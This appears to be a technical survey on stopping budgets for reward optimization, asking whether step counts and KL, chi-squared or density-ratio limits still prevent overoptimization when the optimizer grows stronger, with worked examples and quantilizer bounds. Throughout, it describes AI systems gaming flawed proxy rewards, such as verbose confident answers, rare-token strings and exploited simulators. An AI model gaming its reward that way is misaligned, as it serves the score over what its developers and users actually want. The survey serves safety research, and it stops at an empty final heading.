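# Whether step and divergence budgets carry over between optimizers of different strength

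## Stopping budgets and what makes one optimizer stronger than another

Developers of AI systems can rarely measure what they want directly. Judging whether a summary is good, or whether a robot really picked up the cup, takes time and money, so they train the system against a cheaper score that stands in for the goal. This usually helps at first, but if training goes on long enough it often makes the system worse, because the score keeps improving in ways that have nothing to do with the goal. A common precaution is to stop after a set number of training steps, or once the system's behaviour has moved a set distance from where it began. Developers normally find such a limit by trying out one training procedure, and it is an open question whether the limit still works with a stronger one.

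### A language model and its reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Their **true objective** was summaries that a careful reader would judge to convey the post well. Having people read every summary produced in training was impractical, so the researchers showed people pairs of summaries, asked which was better, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model takes a post and a summary and returns one number, which is the **proxy**.

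The **policy** is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible summary of a post. Training began from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. This model is the **reference policy**, the starting point for measuring how far training has gone. The model being trained wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the trained model's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from each score, which was larger the more probable the summary was under the trained model than under the reference policy. They did this partly to keep the model from writing text too unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

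"Optimizer" here means the algorithm together with its settings, the number of samples and the model in training. An **exploit** is behaviour that scores high on the proxy and low on the true objective. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples from chat models: long, confident but unhelpful answers, and strings of rare tokens that raise the reward model's output.

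The proxy can also be success in a learned simulation. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action. The proxy is success in the predicted video, and the true objective is success on the physical robot. If the video shows a firm grasp that would fail in reality, training rewards the failed grasp. In an early example from *World Models* (2018), an agent practised a video game inside a learned copy of it and exploited an error in the copy by moving in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a stronger policy may visit exactly the states where the simulator is least reliable.

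### The rise and fall

As training proceeds, the proxy score typically keeps rising, while the true objective rises for a while, peaks and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this pattern in detail. The stretch after the peak is called **overoptimization**. This plausibly happens because most early ways of raising the proxy score also improve the summary, and once those run out, the score can rise only by exploiting the proxy's errors. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized model does improve on new examples, but only in its proxy score.

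*Critical-State RL* (2026) contains a toy version that can be worked through by hand. Let θ stand for how far training has gone. The proxy is 1 − e^(−θ), which rises towards 1 and never falls. The true objective is the proxy minus cθ, and it peaks when the proxy's slope, e^(−θ), has fallen to c, at θ = −ln c. With c = 0.15, the peak comes at about step 10, where the true objective is 0.565. By step 60 the proxy has reached 0.969 and the true objective has dropped to 0.449. Nothing in the proxy's curve marks the peak. Its position also depends heavily on the proxy's flaw, coming at step 22 with c = 0.08 and at step 2 with c = 0.45. A stopping point can therefore fail to carry over even when the optimizer stays the same.

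Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for a broad family of sampling methods the true objective has at most one turning point as optimization increases, so it can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount is harmless to select on, because it still ranks the responses correctly. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise recommends checking whether a learned simulator ranks policies in the right order. Errors become dangerous when they are concentrated in the responses that optimization favours.

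### Budgets, KL divergence and best-of-n

A **stopping budget** is a limit on optimization that developers fix in advance. Without one, they would have to monitor the true objective and stop when it drops, which requires measurements that are too expensive. In *ReDiF* (2025), on training fast image generators, the training reward could keep rising after the images had stopped improving, so the developers set the length of training once, using a separate measure of image quality, and kept to it. For language models, the limit is more often a distance from a reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a "divergence budget" as the consensus recipe and formulates it as finding the policy with the highest average proxy score among those whose divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

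The usual divergence is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a sound summary and an exploit, and the reference policy gives them 99% and 1%. Training moves the policy to 50% each. Then

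KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL to measure how much optimization has taken place. It gives the KL for a special case in which a sampler draws responses until one falls in a chosen set, then returns that one. The KL is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so keeping only the top 1% of responses gives a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

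KL measures how far a policy has moved, but not in which direction. Wahi gives an example with three responses. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, all three are worthless, and the proxy wrongly awards a point to the second. A policy with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the reference and picks the overrated response less often than the reference does. A policy with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away and picks it more often. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that changes unrelated to the reward can use up KL to no effect, while small, well-aimed changes could alter behaviour substantially on a small budget.

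One simple optimizer has a standard expression for its KL. **Best-of-n** draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The expression is

log n − (n−1)/n,

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Many papers have used it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the true KL can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit. It is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which usually holds for long texts and moderate n. Anyone who converts a sample count into nats in order to compare best-of-n with PPO is relying on that condition.

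### Four ways to be stronger

One optimizer can be stronger than another because its search method is more efficient, meaning that with the same proxy and reference policy, it gains more proxy score per nat of KL divergence from that reference. No policy at the same KL divergence earns a higher average proxy score than the **tilted policy**, which multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its scaled proxy score and then rescales the results to sum to one. Computing this policy exactly for a language model would mean summing over every possible continuation of a text, as Khalaf and colleagues note, so practical methods only approximate it.

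An optimizer can also be stronger because it applies the same method with more samples or larger steps. Best-of-64 is stronger than best-of-4 in this sense, and so is PPO with a higher learning rate. In the toy above, doubling the step size would reach the peak in about half as many steps. The KL at the peak would stay the same, because the toy has only one direction in which to move, rather than the many that a real policy has.

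A larger or better-informed policy can produce behaviour that a smaller one practically never produces. It also has its own reference policy, so its divergence is measured from a different starting point. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million in a small model and one in a hundred in a large one, raising it to half of all responses requires 6.2 nats of divergence in the small model and 1.6 in the large. A budget of 3 nats would therefore prevent that outcome in the small model but allow it in the large one.

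Finally, the policy may get finer actions or observations. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines "optimization power" as the effective search space of policies, which depends on model size, training steps, actions and observations. Its traffic simulation rounds a car's acceleration to coarser or finer multiples. Its epidemic simulation varies how many people get tested, which changes how accurately the policy observes infections. For a language model, the counterpart might be a new tool. Wahi warns that a change that grants file access may matter mainly because it exposes an answer key.

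A new generation of models may well bring a better algorithm, more computing power, a larger network and more tools at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them changed the stopping point.

### What it would mean for a budget to carry over

Someone who calls a budget "safe" for a stronger optimizer could mean either of two things.

The first is a **worst-case bound** on how far any policy within the budget can fall below the reference policy on the true objective, regardless of how the policy was found. If such a bound holds, it applies to optimizers of any strength, provided they stay within the budget and the reference policy stays the same.

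The second concerns **peak location**, the budget at which the true objective is highest. Khalaf and colleagues call a sampling method's setting at this peak its hacking threshold. A budget carries over in this sense if the true objective peaks at the same budget for the stronger optimizer as for the weaker one, so that a developer can measure the peak once and reuse it.

A budget can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the proxy's error always lies within a range of width 1. Wahi derives from a standard inequality that the average overestimate can then grow by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.2 for a budget of 0.08 nats. Any policy within that budget that scores at least as well on the proxy as the reference policy therefore loses at most 0.2 on the true objective, whether it came from PPO, best-of-n or another algorithm. But the true objective might peak at 0.02 nats under one optimizer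 and at 2 nats under another, so the same budget would stop the first too late and the second far too early, even though the bound holds for both.

Conversely, two PPO runs that differ only in step size may follow nearly the same path and both peak at 5 nats, so measuring the first would tell a developer where to stop the second. But neither run comes near many of the policies within 5 nats. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred requires only 0.08 nats of divergence, and if that behaviour is deleting a customer's database, the average loss can be enormous. Wahi likewise distinguishes the largest error available within a budget from the error a particular optimizer encounters, and matching peaks are evidence only about the latter.

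### The candidate measures

The choice of unit for a budget can change which of two policies counts as farther away. The main alternatives to KL are the chi-squared divergence and a density-ratio cap. The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1, squares the probabilities and so penalises large increases in rare behaviour more heavily. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that it supports guarantees that KL cannot. A density-ratio cap limits how many times more likely any single response may become. The results for the two shifts from the examples above are as follows.

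| Change in the exploit's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 24 | 50 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 |

By KL the first change is about twenty times the larger. By the other two measures the second is larger.

Training could also stop once the proxy score reaches a set value, which is appealing because every optimizer pushes that score up. Distance in parameters, meaning how far the network's weights have moved, is easy to compute, but the same distance can change behaviour a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the direction. The number of training steps is the easiest limit to enforce, but how far each step moves the policy depends on the learning rate, the batch of data and the gradient, and a stronger optimizer may differ in all of them.

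## Theory of step counts

A training step moves the policy further under some optimizers than under others, so a developer needs to convert a step budget before reusing it with a different optimizer. Statisticians have worked out in detail how to do this for one classical problem, least-squares regression, when the developer knows how both optimizers work.

### Gradient descent on least squares

In least-squares regression, a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, and training seeks the weights that minimize the average squared error on a sample of data. The error on the sample is the proxy, and the error on new data is the true objective. The two diverge because the weights can fit the noise in the sample as well as the signal. Strictly, this is overfitting, which Lambert distinguishes from overoptimization, but it produces the same rise and fall in performance on the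 true objective.

Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the error. Let h be the step size, t the number of steps, and s the variance of the data along one direction in feature space. After t steps, the weights have moved a fraction 1 − (1 − hs)^t of the distance along that direction to the values that fit the sample best. For small steps this is close to 1 − e^(−hts), which depends on h and t only through their product. A thousand steps of size 0.01 and a hundred steps of size 0.1 both give ht = 10, and where s = 0.1 they cover 63.2% and 63.4% of the distance.

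Ridge regression gets to similar weights without stopping early. It minimizes the sample error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and covers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way in a direction with variance s. Setting λ = 1/(ht) makes the two methods roughly agree. With ht = 10, ridge covers 91%, 50% and 9.1% of the way in directions with variance 1, 0.1 and 0.01, while gradient descent covers nearly 100%, 63% and 9.5%. Both cover the smallest fraction in the low-variance directions, where noise does the most damage. Stopping early therefore acts like a penalty on large weights, and the penalty weakens as training continues.

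*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that with very small steps, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/(ht), wherever training stops. An exact match requires a penalty that treats each direction differently according to the data. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) estimates such a penalty from a run stopped at step 500, and minimizing the penalized error recovers the weights of the stopped run.

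In one simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, Ali and colleagues found that the errors of the two methods differed by a factor of up to 1.216 when they matched the methods by λ = 1/(ht), but by no more than 1.005 when they matched them by the length of the weight vector. Since training starts at zero, that length is the distance the parameters have travelled, so distance was a better unit for matching than time here. Ali and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

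The step size can also change during a run. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, let it shrink in proportion to 1/(t+1)^a, with a between 0 and 1, and derive a stopping step of m^(1/((2r+2)(1−a))), where m is the sample size and r describes how smooth the target function is. For m = 10,000 and r = 1, that means 10 steps at constant size (a = 0) or 100 steps with a = 1/2. When each schedule stops at its own step count, the guaranteed error falls with sample size at the same rate. A developer who changed the schedule but kept the old step count would stop at the wrong step.

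Early stopping matches ridge less closely in some settings. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) proves that with very many features, even the best-timed stop generally does worse than a well-chosen ridge penalty. Taking too many steps can also do far more harm than it does in least squares. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that in logistic regression, which predicts a yes or no, the excess error in predicted probabilities vanishes with a suitable stop and grows to infinity without one.

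### Momentum

Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one, so steps get longer while they keep going in the same direction. On a constant slope of 1, gradient descent with step size h travels ht in t steps. Nesterov's method, a common form of momentum, travels about ht²/8, which is 12.5 times as far after 100 steps.

Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, work out the consequences for stopping. The equivalent ridge penalty falls like 1/t² with momentum, where it falls like 1/t without. Leaving out constants, their upper bound on the excess error with n observations is

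1/t + t/n for gradient descent, and 1/t² + t²/n with momentum.

The first term in each sum is signal that the model has yet to learn, and the second is noise that it has absorbed from the sample. The sum is smallest at t = n^(1/2) without momentum and at t = n^(1/4) with it. With 10,000 observations, this means stopping after 100 steps and 10 steps respectively, and the sum is 0.02 in both cases. If a developer finds that 100 steps is best with plain gradient descent, then switches momentum on and keeps the budget, the sum at step 100 rises fiftyfold, to about 1. These are bounds, not measured errors, but in simulations and on a real dataset Pagliana and Rosasco also saw faster progress with no gain in accuracy.

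Momentum also changes how the best step count depends on step size. The equivalent penalty becomes roughly 1/(ht²), so quadrupling the step size halves the best step count, whereas with plain gradient descent it would cut the count to a quarter.

Even after conversion, the match is less reliable for faster methods. Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, prove that the lowest error Nesterov's method reaches is at most 1.6 times the lowest error of ridge, but that no such constant holds along the whole path, because the noise term can grow without limit. The error can also oscillate, so its first rise may not mark the best stopping point. Hucker, Reiß and Stark (2025), in *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression*, study conjugate gradients, a still faster method, and can bound its prediction error by that of gradient descent only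 after transforming the iteration numbers.

All the exact conversions depend on the squared error having the same curvature everywhere. The loss of a neural network trained against a reward model does not have constant curvature, so for PPO on a language model the conversions are at best a guide to which settings matter.

### An exploit that grows with each step

The link between stopping and penalties extends beyond least squares. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) connects mirror descent, a broad family of methods, to penalties that measure distance in other ways. One of those distances is KL divergence, which allows a worked example with a policy.

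The example uses the natural policy gradient, an algorithm that corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect behaviour. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the update for a policy with a separate parameter for every response. The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of the step size h times the response's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A response's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. If an exploit scores 1 point higher on the proxy than every other response, each step multiplies the exploit's odds by e^h.

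After t steps, the result is exactly the tilted policy with the proxy score scaled by ht, which maximizes the average proxy score minus KL/(ht). Early stopping therefore again acts as a penalty with weight 1/(ht), but here the penalty is on KL divergence and the equivalence is exact.

If the exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, its odds start at 1 to 9,999 and become even when ht = ln 9,999, or about 9.21. The **onset** is the training step at which exploits make up a stated share of behaviour, here half. The table shows the onset for two step sizes and two reference policies.

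| Exploit's reference probability | Step size h | Onset (step) | Exploit's share at step 50 | KL at one half (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 92 | 1.5% | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | about 18 | nearly 100% | 3.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | about 46 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | about 9 | nearly 100% | 1.6 |

A developer who tested the first optimizer would consider a 50-step budget safe. With steps five times larger, the exploit appears in nearly every response by the end of the same budget. A KL budget carries over better here, because the exploit reaches half of responses at 3.9 nats in both runs, which start from the same reference policy.

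As in the earlier comparison of a small and a large model, the KL budget does not carry over to a reference policy that starts closer to the exploit. A budget of 1.6 nats is enough to raise the exploit's probability from 1 in 100 to one half, but would raise it from 1 in 10,000 to only about 23%.

In this example, the product ht carries over between step sizes as well as KL does, but only because each response's reward is fixed. In a task with many successive actions, the value of an action depends on what the policy does next. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the general formula, in which the exponent is the sum of step size times value over all the policies along the way. Those values change as the policy changes, so two runs with the same total step size can end at different policies.

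A step count alone gives no worst-case bound, because a single step with h = 20 takes the exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 99.998%. For this particular algorithm, a limit on ht does give one. If all proxy scores lie within a range of width 1, no response can become more than e^(ht) times as likely as it was initially. Fifty steps of size 0.1 therefore cap the density ratio at 148, which keeps an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 below 1.5%. The cap is useless for an exploit that starts at 1 in 100, since 148 times 1% exceeds 100%.

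A change of algorithm can matter much more than a change of step size. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the ordinary policy gradient, which lacks the natural gradient's correction, is very slow when the best response starts out rare. With two responses and an exploit of probability p, each ordinary step raises the log odds of the exploit by about 2hp(1 − p), while each natural gradient step raises them by h. If the exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 and h = 0.1, it reaches probability one half after about 50,000 ordinary steps, compared with 92 natural gradient steps. The KL divergence at that point is 3.9 nats in both cases.

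These figures are for an optimizer that uses the exact gradient. In practice, the optimizer estimates the gradient from sampled responses, and a batch of 500 has only about a 5% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Training cannot reward the exploit until it appears in a sample.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training language models on tasks with checkable answers, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula in *Goldilocks RL* (2026) implies that the gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the probability of success. If only the exploit earns the reward, the gap is 100 when the exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 2 when its probability reaches one half. A rare exploit therefore receives its largest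 advantage at the beginning, and the constant advantage of 1 in the example no longer applies.

The word "step" can also mean different things. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO in rounds. Each round finds the best policy given the previous one, so one round may correspond to many gradient steps. Under mild assumptions, the probability of success settles at a fixed level above the reference policy's. Once a run is close to that level, extra rounds change little, and the level matters more than the round at which the run stops.

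### A stopping rule computed during training

Developers can also fix a rule in advance that sets the stopping point separately for each run. *Early Stopping and Non-Parametric Regression* derives such a rule for regression, using only the training data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for cases where the reward is wrong.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of a task with a finite number of states and actions. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, so training on a fixed reward means moving through this solid in a fixed direction until a face blocks the path.

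This picture also explains why the true reward rises and then falls. The true reward rises as long as the policy can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward and that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and its new direction may point away from the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues measure a proxy's quality by the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, after removing differences that no policy can affect, such as a constant added to every reward. An angle of zero means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The developer supplies an upper limit θ on this angle, and the set of possible true rewards consists of every reward of a given magnitude within θ of the proxy. Training stops at the first policy i where the next update would satisfy

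(J(i+1) − J(i)) / ‖η(i+1) − η(i)‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖.

Here J is the average proxy reward, η is the occupancy measure, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after the same removal. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy reward, this gain is ‖R‖ cos φ. Some reward in the set may lie a further θ away, and its average value starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. With θ at 30 degrees, for example, training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum.

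A small example shows how the rule behaves with different optimizers. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start: a useless one, a good one and an exploit. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 1.2, and their true values are 0, 1 and 0.5. The angle between the two rewards is 39 degrees. The average true value starts at 0.5 and returns to 0.5 if training runs until the policy always chooses the exploit. The table shows where the rule stops three optimizers, including steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

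| Optimizer | Updates before stopping | KL (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient, h = 0.1 | 25 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Natural policy gradient, h = 0.5 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Steepest ascent | 1 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

For each of the three optimizers, the rule stops at the peak of that optimizer's path. No single step count would do this for all three, and neither would a single KL budget, because steepest ascent peaks at a higher KL than the natural gradient. The rule is exact here only because there are just two independent directions and θ equals the true angle. With more directions or a looser limit, it tends to stop early.

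Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random processes with up to 512 states. They built both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward in the set would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

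The proof has two parts, which cover different optimization paths. The first compares any two policies, however the optimizer got from one to the other. If an update passes the test, no reward in the set is lower after it than before. If every update passes, no reward in the set ends below its starting value, however strong the optimizer is. A large update may still jump over a peak that smaller ones would have found.

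The second part of the result is that the stopping point is the best one on the path for the least favourable reward in the set. This requires the proxy gain per unit of distance to shrink steadily along the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this condition holds for steepest ascent and expect it to hold roughly for most other methods. If the condition fails, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still protects against a fall.

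The rule carries over to a stronger optimizer only if the limit θ is still correct. The angle depends on the proxy, the true objective and the environment, so a better search method or a larger step size does not change it. A new tool can change it by adding actions. An error in θ is most harmful when θ is too low. In the three-response case, a limit of 8 degrees would let steepest ascent reach the exploit, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

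Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the proxy was learned, or from expensive direct judgements of the true reward. If those judgements cover only behaviour that a weaker policy produces, they may miss the proxy's errors on behaviour that only a stronger policy produces, which would make the estimate of θ too low. The rule also needs the occupancy measure of every policy it checks. Developers can approximate this by running the policy many times, which the researchers describe as potentially expensive and noisy. For a language model, every partial text is a separate state, so most entries in the occupancy measure would never appear in a sample.

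## Divergence bounds that hold for every optimizer

A limit on divergence does not require converting steps between optimizers, because it restricts the final policy regardless of how the optimizer reached it. Several theorems use such a limit to derive a lower or upper bound on the true objective. Each theorem assumes something about the proxy or its errors, and some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

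### The KL bound

Let g(y) be the proxy's error on response y, meaning the proxy score minus the true value. Optimization does damage when the new policy has a higher average error than the reference policy, because the increase in error adds to the proxy score without adding to the true value. A limit on KL divergence also limits this increase.

The derivation starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

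E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E₀[exp(f)].

Here E_π is an average under the new policy and E₀ is an average under the reference policy. Multiplying the reference policy's probabilities by exp(f) and rescaling them to sum to one gives a reweighted policy. The KL divergence from π to this reweighted policy equals KL(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[f] + ln E₀[exp(f)]. The inequality follows because a KL divergence is never negative.

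The next step needs the assumption. An error is sub-Gaussian with scale s if its tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Formally, with m as the average error under the reference policy, every number λ must satisfy

ln E₀[exp(λ(g − m))] ≤ λ²s²/2.

Putting f = λ(g − m) into the first inequality and dividing by a positive λ gives

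E_π[g] − m ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/s, where it equals **s·√(2·KL)**, so the average error can rise by at most that amount. With s = 1, the limit is 2 points for a budget of 2 nats and 4 points for 8 nats. A policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy on the proxy can lose at most s·√(2·KL) on the true objective.

Wahi's bound of √(KL/2) for errors within a range of width 1 is the special case s = 1/2. When the error is normally distributed, some policy reaches the general bound exactly, because shifting the mean by δ requires δ²/(2s²) nats.

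Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, applies the same inequality to the proxy score. If the score is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no algorithm, however good, can raise its average by more than s·√(2·KL). With slightly heavier tails, the limit becomes s·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures the extra heaviness. For s = 1 and c = 0.5, a budget of 8 nats allows a rise of 8 instead of 4. If the tails are heavy enough, no KL budget limits the error. Mroueh considers it unrealistic to assume a bounded score, because reward models usually end in a linear layer whose output has no upper limit.

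A developer can check the sub-Gaussian assumption only in part. They can estimate the typical error by sampling responses from the reference policy and paying for true judgements. But a larger budget involves a larger λ, which gives more weight to rare responses. With s = 1 and a budget of 8 nats, λ is 4, and errors of around 4 points dominate the average in the assumption. A normal distribution produces errors above 4 about three times in 100,000 draws, so a direct check would take hundreds of thousands of true judgements.

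The typical error can also be badly misleading. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except on one behaviour, which it overrates by 1,000 points and which has a reference probability of one in a million. The standard deviation of the error is 1, but the smallest s that satisfies the assumption is about 190. If training raises the behaviour to 1% of responses, at a KL of 0.08 nats, the average error rises by 10 points. With s = 1, the formula would have predicted a rise of at most 0.4. A sample of 10,000 reference responses would have had a 99% chance of not including the behaviour at all.

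### Chi-squared and density-ratio limits

The chi-squared divergence gives a similar bound under a weaker assumption. The average error can rise by at most the error's standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The rise equals the sum of (π − π₀)(g − m) over all responses, and each term is the product of √π₀·(g − m) and (π − π₀)/√π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of the error's variance times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

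This bound requires only a finite variance. In the example of the overrated behaviour, the standard deviation is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 100, so the bound is 10 points, which equals the actual rise. The standard deviation is again hard to measure, because an estimate from the 10,000 judgements that missed the behaviour would also have been far too low.

If the density ratio is capped at R, the average of any nonnegative loss can grow by a factor of at most R, because each term in the average grows by at most that factor. This bound requires no assumption about tails or variance.

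A density-ratio cap of 1,000 also keeps the chi-squared divergence below 999 and the KL below ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Limiting either divergence does not cap the density ratio, and this affects how common a rare behaviour can become. The table gives the highest probability it can reach under each limit. The first row uses 3.9 nats, the KL at which the exploit in the step-count example went from 1 in 10,000 to half of all responses.

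| Limit | Behaviour starting at 1 in 10,000 | Behaviour starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 3.9 nats | 50% | 33% |
| KL of 6.9 nats | 80% | 55% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 999 | 32% | 3.2% |
| Density ratio of 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

A KL limit gives little extra protection when the behaviour starts out a hundred times rarer. Raising a behaviour's probability from q to p takes roughly p·ln(p/q) nats, which grows only logarithmically as q shrinks. The chi-squared divergence is roughly p²/q, so it grows in proportion to the rarity, 1/q. If the one-in-a-million behaviour costs a million dollars each time, the reference policy loses an average of one dollar per response. A policy within 3.9 nats of it could lose about $330,000 per response, while one within the density-ratio cap could lose at most $1,000.

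### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule that satisfies a density-ratio cap by construction. It ranks the possible actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the reference probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states that choosing from the top 10% is therefore guaranteed to cause at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the reference policy, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

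Best-of-n also caps how much a response's probability can increase. It can return a response only if that response is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the response's reference probability. For n = 1,000, Mroueh's formulas give upper bounds of 5.9 nats on the KL divergence and 499 on the chi-squared divergence. PPO has no such built-in cap, since gradient steps can multiply the probability of a single response by any factor.

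Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which assumptions the guarantee needs. Carey models the true objective as the proxy plus a hidden reward that the designer failed to specify. If the hidden reward averages at least −k under the reference policy and never exceeds c, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy score minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q.

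The last term can be large even when k = 0. Suppose the hidden reward averages zero under the reference policy and is never above 1 (c = 1). With q = 0.01, the guarantee still allows a loss of 99 points, because the hidden reward could be +1 on nearly every action and hugely negative on a few, and the quantilizer might make those few a hundred times as likely. If c = 0, the hidden reward is never positive, and only the k/q term remains.

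When the hidden reward has an upper limit, no other strategy with the same maximum density ratio has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that a designer who can specify a safe policy, but knows only that costs are never negative, might as well quantilize. Carey proves that this advantage disappears without the upper limit. If the hidden reward has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the reference policy or optimizing the proxy outright. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

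The most important assumption is therefore that the reference policy's average hidden cost is small. *When to use quantilization* defends it by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. This assumption is easier to check than the shape of a tail because it concerns one average over behaviour that the developer can observe. If a reference policy has gone through N uses without an incident, the incident rate is probably below 3/N. With a cap of 1,000, a developer would need about 300,000 uses without an incident to conclude that the rate after optimization is probably below 1%. A newly trained model does not have a record that long, although human workers may.

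MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the caps multiply, so ten successive choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. A designer could quantilize over whole sequences instead, but would then have to sample and score them.

Carey also tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard environments: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. Reinforcement learning on the proxy alone exploited it in all three environments, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the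 other two environments. One of those was pinball, the only environment where the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and a network that imitates a few hundred recorded games only approximates one.

### The most proxy reward at a given KL

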